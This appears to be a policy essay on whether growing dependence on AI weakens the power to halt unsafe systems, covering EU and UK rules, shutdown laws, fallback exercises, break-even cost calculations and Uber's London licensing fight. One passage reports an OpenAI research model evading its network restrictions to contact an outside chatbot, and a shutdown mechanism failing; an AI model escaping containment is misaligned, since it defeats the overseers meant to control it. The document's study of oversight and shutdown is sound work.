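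An insurer that rents an AI model to assess claims must identify another supplier or a way to do the work itself, plan how to move its data there, and test the plan "sufficiently". Its contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period. Such a clause could have helped Idaho when a publisher stopped cooperating with the state's new assessment of disabled people's needs.

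The transition clause helps least when a regulator acts against the provider. If an authority orders the provider to shut down a model immediately, the insurer cannot use its contract to keep the model running. The insurer therefore needs a fallback that works without the provider's help. Article 28 also does not specify how much testing is sufficient, so a firm might count a meeting about its exit plan as a test.

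The same law sets out how regulators must take dependence into account. In November 2025 the EU named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure (Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026)). If one of them ignores recommendations about a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts. The authorities must first consider whether this would endanger the firms' business, and must give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. A firm that has tested its plan can leave sooner and has a weaker argument for delay. Article 79 of the AI Act does not include a step for considering dependence in this way.

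### Britain's critical third parties

Britain began overseeing technology suppliers to its financial sector on 13 July 2026. The Treasury chose units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first *critical third parties* (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury may designate a company only if a failure of its services could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in the system (HM Treasury, 2024). A cloud outage in October 2025, which affected many financial firms, had made this danger clear (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

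The designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict). They must also prepare for the end of a service, including its transfer to someone else. Financial firms still have to understand their own dependence on a supplier and review their exit arrangements (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).

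The first list contains no company whose main business is developing AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their clouds, but the oversight covers only "systemic services" for finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Those services may not include a bank's chatbot.

Most of the regime is about keeping services running. A cloud company can satisfy much of it by adding a second data centre, which protects customers if the power fails but not if an authority recalls the model that runs in both.

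### Laws on switching AI off

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system, override its output, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The July 2026 amendments kept this text, as Osborne Clarke's version shows, but postponed the start of the high-risk rules. Many older systems are exempt.

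A safe state for the machine may not be safe for the people who rely on it. If a surgical robot withdraws its instruments and freezes, the patient is safe only if a surgeon can finish the operation. When a benefits office stops its sorting software, claimants go unpaid. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but the article does not require the deployer to have anyone who can do the system's work.

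California nearly enacted a broader duty in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would carry one out. They would also have had to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water supply when deciding on one.

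That last duty would have been hard to fulfil because a developer often cannot tell which power companies use its model, particularly if they bought it as part of another company's product. The bill would have required the developer to consider disruption, but it would not have required customers to report that they depended on the model or to keep a fallback. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to have a shutdown capability.

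Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly protects people's freedom to own and use computers, but one section sets duties for deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The version that passed instead requires a reasonable risk management policy based on a recognised framework. The deployer writes this policy after deploying the system, when operators may already have forgotten how to run the plant by hand.

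Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer governs its internal use of models. It found a named role with the power to expand a model's deployment, but none with the power to reduce it or order a pause. Companies may have given someone these powers without saying so publicly. A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by recording, for each shift, the name of one person who can stop the system.

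### OpenAI's 35 seconds

AI developers can stop their own research work quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists the system among the company's safeguards.

Each research job has an identifier. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends that identifier to OpenAI's Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program, because the servers that run the model do the check (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*,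 2026).

A stop function that nobody has tested recently is weak evidence that an organisation can stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

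When OpenAI interrupts a research job, it mostly loses time and can restart the job. If it cut off ChatGPT, it could perhaps stop the computers just as fast, but hundreds of millions of people would lose the service with no date for its return. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services have a separate architecture with their own takedown procedures, so the 35-second figure does not apply to them.

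Control Room also blocks all output from the jobs it covers when it fails. That is sensible in a laboratory, where a false alarm does little harm. In a hospital, the same design would turn every fault in the control system into an outage, so it would be reasonable only if a fallback could take over within minutes.

### A stop exercise for a benefits office

The best way to find out whether an organisation can manage without a system is to turn the system off. Suppose the benefits office from earlier had prepared before any court case and kept enough practised caseworkers to sort 8,000 of its 10,000 daily claims. Once a year it could run an exercise like this:

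1. **What goes off.** For a random fifth of new claims, 2,000 a day, caseworkers get no help from the sorting software. They also lose access to public chatbots, because otherwise the office might only be testing a different AI. Only a fifth of the fallback team takes part, which keeps the workload realistic. On one of the days, technicians also cut the software's links to the three other systems that read its results.
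2. **How long.** The exercise lasts five working days. In a test of a few hours, staff can skip lunch and postpone whatever is difficult.
3. **Who watches.** The regulator picks the week and sends an observer. Any caseworker can send an urgent claim back to the software if a delay would leave someone without rent or food, but the office must count it as a failure.
4. **What counts as a pass.** The office has to meet every standard in the table, which also gives one imaginary set of results.

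| Measure | Pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last automated decision | At most 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| Claims sorted each day | At least 1,600 of 2,000 | 1,900 on Monday, falling to 1,540 on Friday |
| Wrong flags in a sample of 1,000 decisions | At most 30 | 24 |
| Urgent claims sent back to the software | None | 3 |
| Connected systems that keep working | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

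The office fails even though it sorts 8,600 of 10,000 claims (86%) over the week, above the standard of 80%, because staff relied on overtime and were below the standard by Friday. For a shutdown that lasted weeks, 77% would be a better guess than 86%. The rent subsidy system also still accepts only files from the software, a problem the office can now fix before a court is waiting.

An office that wants to keep its software might not mind failing the test, because a bad result would help it ask a court for more time later. Failure should therefore carry a penalty, such as a ban on adding new uses of the software until the office passes a repeat test, to be held within three months.

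A hospital needs more caution, since a missed tumour is worse than a late form. For a week, its doctors could read scans without AI while the tool runs in the background. A colleague would check the tool's output before each patient goes home, so the tool could still catch what the doctors missed. The hospital would learn how well its doctors perform without AI.

### What it costs to be ready

If the office had not prepared and could sort only 4,000 claims a day by hand, an immediate shutdown would cost claimants about €41 million in its first 60 days, assuming each day of delay costs €5 per claim. With a fallback that could sort 8,000 claims a day, the cost would be about €8 million. Preparation would therefore save claimants roughly €33 million if a shutdown happened.

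The office needs 80 more practised caseworkers for this if each can sort 50 claims a day. Suppose each costs €250 a day.

- If the 80 have other jobs and practise sorting one day a month, the cost is 80 × 12 × 250 = €240,000 a year. That is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above about 0.7%.
- If they do nothing but wait for a shutdown, the cost is 80 × 220 × 250 = €4.4 million a year, and the chance would have to be above 13%.

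Regular practice is clearly better value if the caseworkers can drop their other work in an emergency and one day of practice a month keeps up their skills. The second assumption is a guess, and a yearly exercise would test it.

With a second supplier, the office has to pay for another contract, connect another product and check updates to both. The second product may also be worse. If it wrongly flags 3% of claims instead of 2%, sending it a tenth of the work to keep it ready means about ten more wrong flags every day. These errors would harm claimants for the sake of a precaution that may never be needed, so a less burdensome way to keep the product ready, such as a full test every quarter, may be fairer.

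These preparations don't make sense for every AI tool. An office that uses a chatbot to polish its newsletter doesn't need an exit plan, because staff can write the newsletter themselves or publish it late.

### Suppliers with the same defect

A second supplier helps only if it is likely to stay available when the first has to stop. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance per year of having to stop. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both have to stop in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose both used training data from the same source. If there is a 4% chance that a court finds that data unlawful and stops both, and each has only about a 1% chance of having to stop for a reason of its own, the chance of losing both is still about 4%. Paying for a second supplier has then reduced the risk of being left with none only from 5% to about 4%. Engineers call the loss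 of both to a shared cause a *common-cause failure*.

Two suppliers may use the same cloud service or model, and even separately built models can share a defect, as Fable 5 and its rivals did. A buyer should therefore ask each supplier whose servers and model it uses and where the training data came from, and choose a fallback that differs in whatever seems most likely to go wrong. An older program with fixed rules may do the job worse than a rival model, but it is much less likely to have the same fault.

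Even trained staff cannot replace a system if the work itself is unlawful. If a court strikes down the tax office's power to score citizens for fraud risk, officials who calculate the same scores by hand are also breaking the law. The office needs a different, lawful way to choose which returns to check, such as picking them at random, and it can practise that in advance too.

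## Whether dependence weakens the power to halt unsafe systems

Organisations without a fallback will tell an authority that the consequences of stopping their AI system would be too severe. If more organisations lack a fallback each year, authorities may stop fewer unsafe systems even if the law stays the same. Article 79 of the AI Act gives an authority the same power to recall a tool whether three hospitals use it or three thousand do. But officials may want evidence of greater danger before they recall a more widely used tool, and the level of danger they require may rise as people come to depend on AI.

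Officials can reasonably tolerate somewhat more risk before halting an AI system that society depends on, because stopping a widely used tool does more damage. The worry is that they will leave very dangerous systems running, or will hesitate for reasons that have little to do with what the public would lose from a halt.

### A break-even calculation

Three quantities determine where the threshold should be. *H* is the expected harm from each month of continued use, which is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would cause. *S* is the loss from each month without the system, with the fallback in use. *T* is the number of months it would take to replace the system.

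- Stopping now costs *S* × *T*, because people go without the system until a substitute is ready.
- A phase-out costs *H* × *T*, because the system goes on doing harm until then.

*T* appears on both sides and cancels out, so stopping now does less harm whenever *H* is greater than *S*. A long replacement time increases the harm from the wrong choice but does not change which choice is wrong.

Replacement time does matter if it is shorter under one option. Italy's ban on ChatGPT led to changes in four weeks, while the Danish schools, whose ban was on hold, took about two years to make theirs. If a shutdown halves the replacement time by making everyone hurry, stopping is the better option once *H* exceeds half of *S*.

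Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to schedule operations, and a regulator finds a security flaw in it. Each month there is a 2% chance that criminals will break in and publish patients' records, which would do €100 million of damage, so *H* is €2 million a month. If the regulator halted the system and the hospitals had no fallback, cancelled operations would cost patients €6 million a month. Replacing the system would take six months. All these figures are invented.

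| Share of the work the fallback can do | Loss per month (*S*) | Cost of stopping now | Cost of a phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €6 million | €36 million | €12 million |
| 50% | €3 million | €18 million | €12 million |
| 80% | €1.2 million | €7.2 million | €12 million |

The two costs are equal when the fallback can do about 67% of the work. The table is based on the assumption that losses fall in proportion to that share. In practice, losses could fall faster because staff would schedule the most urgent operations first, but losses could also grow each month as a backlog builds.

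This flaw stays open as long as the system is connected, however little the hospitals use it. Many other defects do less harm when people use the system less, so a regulator can limit the software to work that staff cannot yet take over, as at the benefits office. If the hospitals' €2 million of harm fell in proportion to use, a fallback covering 80% of the work would cut the cost of the phase-out from €12 million to €2.4 million, less than the cost of a full stop.

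### Doubt, lasting harm and who bears it

Regulators seldom know *H*. Suppose the hospitals have a 50% fallback, and experts disagree about the flaw. There is a 75% chance that it is hard to exploit, which would make *H* €0.4 million a month, and a 25% chance that it is easy, which would make *H* €6.8 million. The average is still €2 million, so a phase-out still looks cheaper than stopping. But if a month's investigation would settle the question, the regulator can do better than either:

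1. It leaves the system on for that month, at an expected cost of €2 million.
2. If the flaw turns out to be easy to exploit, it stops the system for the other five months, which costs €15 million. If not, it continues the phase-out, which costs €2 million.
3. The expected total is 2 + (0.25 × 15) + (0.75 × 2) = €7.25 million.

Switching the system off during the investigation raises the total to €8.25 million, still well below the €12 million for a fixed phase-out, and prevents anyone from using the flaw to steal records in the meantime. A regulator that fears lasting harm might consider that worth the extra million. The same reasoning could support a brief suspension like that of Fable 5 in June 2026, as long as someone actually investigates and the suspension ends when the investigation does.

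Lasting harm deserves extra weight because a regulator can switch a system back on but cannot retrieve published records. However, a shutdown can also do lasting harm, for example to a patient whose operation comes too late.

Courts may also treat a small chance of disaster differently from this calculation. A 0.1% monthly chance of losing €10 billion makes *H* €10 million, more than any value of *S* in the table. A judge who asks whether harm is likely, as in the Dakota Access case, might give that chance no weight.

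Comparing total costs also leaves out who bears them. Suppose a system wrongly denies 2,000 people €500 each per month, while stopping it would cost a million users €3 each per month. Continued use is cheaper overall, at €1 million a month rather than €3 million. But 2,000 people then lose money they may need for rent so that others can each save €3. A court that protects individual rights does not have to accept that, and could at least make the system's owner compensate them. The provider can also send one message asking all its users to protest, while the people wrongly denied money may not know about each other.

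### Why the threshold might rise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, economies and governments need people less, and people lose influence. Companies and governments can bring this about just by following ordinary incentives, such as the need to keep up with competitors, without any AI system rebelling.

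On this account, fallbacks can shrink before anyone deploys an AI system, because companies and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills the task requires. If the hospitals stopped training schedulers and their fallback fell from 80% to 50%, phasing the system out would become less harmful than stopping it immediately, even though the flaw would be just as dangerous.

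Kulveit and colleagues also expect that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the harder people will try to get around it. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose money by shutting their systems down. It might also respond less to its citizens, as some governments that depend on oil revenue do.

The argument is theoretical and includes no example of a regulator that wanted to stop an AI system and could not. The Danish employment records described earlier showed almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, though models have improved greatly since. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think intervention is still possible.

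Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to considering only the feedback that makes people's loss of influence worse. People who lose work or autonomy often organise, as American screenwriters did in 2023 and as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. Political conflict could therefore make it easier or harder to stop a system.

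Officials may also hesitate when stopping would be right. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a method from safety engineering to list ways in which people can lose control of an AI system. In one of them, the people in charge know that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to. Their reasons can be:

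- economic, because they would lose revenue or fall behind competitors;
- operational, because an essential service would fail;
- political, because powerful investors resist; or
- psychological, because they have staked their reputations on the project.

Only the operational reason clearly belongs in *S*. Lost revenue is partly a private loss, since a rival may gain what the provider loses, and an official's embarrassment is no loss to the public. Political and psychological reasons can therefore raise the threshold well above the break-even point. This seems to have happened with TikTok in the United States, where users had other video apps but few politicians wanted to be blamed for a ban.

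Barrett and colleagues worked out ways control could fail but did not count how often each failure occurs. They also warn that safeguards decay when nothing goes wrong for a long time, because organisations become complacent. If an authority has not stopped a system for years, its staff may no longer know how to do it.

### Too big to ban: Uber in London

Some companies try to become hard to stop. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. They often start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban", and then ask their users for political support.

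*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a 2016 draft paper by Barry and Pollman, uses the ride-hailing company Uber as its main example. According to the paper, Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told officials not to interfere with its drivers.

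An AI provider could do much the same by selling below cost and making its product hard to remove. Kaplow's point about exemptions also applies, because a company that expects dependence to protect it has a reason to create more of it.

London is a better test than Virginia because its regulator refused Uber a licence twice. Transport for London (TfL) licensed Uber for five years in 2012, then found in September 2017 that it was not a "fit and proper" operator. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) lists TfL's complaints, including that Uber had misled the regulator about how it took bookings and had software that could help it evade regulators.

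Uber told its drivers in *TfL’s decision and what it means for you* (2017) that more than 40,000 of them relied on the app for a living, and that a ban would deprive 3.5 million Londoners of convenient transport. Its petition, *Save Your Uber in London*, gathered 856,146 supporters.

Uber appealed. In January 2018 it was still disputing the complaints, but by the hearing in June it had changed its management and accepted that the refusal had been justified. The judge found it now fit and gave it a 15-month licence with conditions, including independent checks. Uber then received a two-month licence, followed by a second refusal. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) reports that unauthorised drivers had put their photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 uninsured trips.

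Uber won again in September 2020. Its witnesses admitted that staff had not reported the photo problem to senior managers soon enough, according to Fortune (2020), but the judge found no cover-up. He thought Uber had fixed the problem and was fit "despite their historical failings", as Local Government Lawyer's *Uber wins appeal over refusal of London PHV licence* reports. Uber received an 18-month licence, again with conditions, and had to pay more than £374,000 of TfL's costs. Its current licence runs until March 2027 (TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024)).

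The refusals had an effect. The Mayor of London (2018) said the first one had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated, and TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) credits it with improving the company's culture and governance. After the second, TfL told Fortune that Uber had made changes to improve passenger safety. But Uber never had to stop operating, because TfL used its power to refuse a licence mostly as leverage, and passengers bore the remaining risk during the appeals.

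It is unclear whether Uber's size protected it. The law lets any operator keep working while it appeals, and both judges asked whether the company was fit, not whether London could manage without it. London probably could have, because it had black cabs and other minicab firms. Uber's 3.5 million were users, many of whom had other ways to travel.

### Halting a model, a provider or a class

There are also good reasons to think the threshold will stay low. Providers replace their models often, so customers are used to switching, and rivals offer substitutes. An authority can also forbid one dangerous use while allowing others. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the authority wants to halt one model, everything from one provider, or all systems that share a dangerous feature, whoever makes them.

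The hospital example roughly illustrates the difference. The fallback shares below are again invented, and *S* is still €6 million a month without any fallback.

| What stops | Main fallback | Share of the work it can do | Monthly harm that justifies stopping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The provider's previous model | 95% | Above €0.3 million |
| One provider | A rival's model | 70% | Above €1.8 million |
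| A whole class | Staff and older software | 20% | Above €4.8 million |

If the expected harm is €2 million a month, the hospitals should drop a flawed model or provider at once. If every provider's product has the same flaw, they should keep using one of the products during a phase-out. So a flaw that all providers share can be harder to stop than the same flaw in one provider's product.

The argument that dependence erodes the power to halt an unsafe system is weak when the system is a single model. Fable 5's users could go back to an older model the same evening. Users may protest, as they did over GPT-4o, and a successor may have the same defect, but few organisations should need many months to switch between versions.

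Halting a provider is harder. The US defence department did manage to replace Claude, though it took just over seven months. If a very large provider had to stop, its rivals might not have enough computers to take on all its customers at once. A provider can also mobilise its users against regulators, as Uber did, though users with a good alternative have less reason to defend the old product.

When a halt covers a whole class of systems, frequent model replacement and competition hardly help, because newer models and rivals' models may have the same dangerous feature. Falling back on people also becomes harder. One hospital can hire temporary schedulers, but a thousand hospitals would compete for the same few workers. Kulveit and colleagues' point about lost skills matters most in this case. Neither 2026 withdrawal tested a halt on this scale, since each affected only one company's models.

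It is much easier to halt a class of AI systems before anyone uses it. Applying the standard behind the Fable 5 order to every company might have stopped most new releases, as Anthropic warned, but customers could have kept the models they already had. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

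Checks before release cannot find everything. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people may discover how to make a model more capable long after release, for example by connecting it to new tools. By then, other products may depend on the model.

Of the three arguments, only the one for banning a single use also works well for a whole class of systems. A regulator could ban the use of all language models to rank emergency patients and still let hospitals use them to write letters. Such a ban does not help if the danger lies in what the model can do for anyone who gets hold of it, such as breaking into other computers.

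### When continued use is the safer choice

An unlawful system can be safer than what would replace it. Suppose a regulator approved an AI scan reader without a required study, and the tool misses 5 tumours in every 100 while doctors working alone miss 8. If the regulator stopped its use, doctors would miss three more tumours in every 100. The gap could widen if doctors lose skill through using AI, as the Polish endoscopy study suggests they might.

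Stopping a system can also move the harm elsewhere. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that restrictions often push risk into places that nobody monitors. For example, doctors who lose an approved tool might upload scans to a public chatbot. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, but a regulator can check whether it does.

One objection is that a regulator who repeats this reasoning every month will find each time that *S* is larger than *H* and decide to wait, which makes every system permanent. But a phase-out costs *H* × *T* only if somebody is building the replacement. For the hospitals without a fallback, stopping now costs €36 million. Waiting costs €2 million a month, so 18 months of waiting without building a replacement costs just as much and leaves the hospitals no closer to managing without the system. Idaho still had no replacement for its budget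 formula more than nine years after a court rejected it.

That objection is strong against waiting without a plan but weak against a phase-out that ends on time, which would cost the hospitals €12 million. Before allowing another month, a regulator should therefore ask what has changed since the last one. If the fallback can't do more of the work than before, the owner can make the same argument again next month.

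A noncompliant system may be better than any lawful substitute and likely to remain so. The legislature can then change the law to allow it, if the constitution permits. This is better than leaving the law in place while a regulator quietly stops enforcing it, because legislators have to defend the choice in public and can attach conditions.

### What would show who is right

| Observation | If power is eroding | If power is holding |
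|---|---|---|
| Yearly fallback tests | Staff and substitutes can do less of the work each year | Their share is steady or rises |
| Repeated changes of supplier | Each change takes longer | Each takes about as long as the last, or less |
| Breaches of similar gravity | Regulators act later or more mildly against widely used systems | Wide use makes little difference |
| The end of an extension | The owner asks for another and has no substitute | A lawful substitute is running |
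| A serious defect in a model that thousands of businesses have used for a year | The model stays on without limits | The provider or an authority stops or restricts it quickly |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would show how much organisations use AI, but a company can use it heavily and still have a good fallback. Yearly tests of these fallbacks would be more informative, and regulators could start collecting the results now.

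Comparing similarly serious breaches would test the claim most directly, but this is also the hardest comparison to make because regulators publish their orders but seldom their decisions not to act. A regulator that has become reluctant to stop popular systems may therefore look as though it has found fewer problems. Each authority could record every case in which it considered stopping a system and decided not to, along with its estimates of *H* and *S* at the time. After several years, an auditor could check whether officials had become willing to tolerate more danger.
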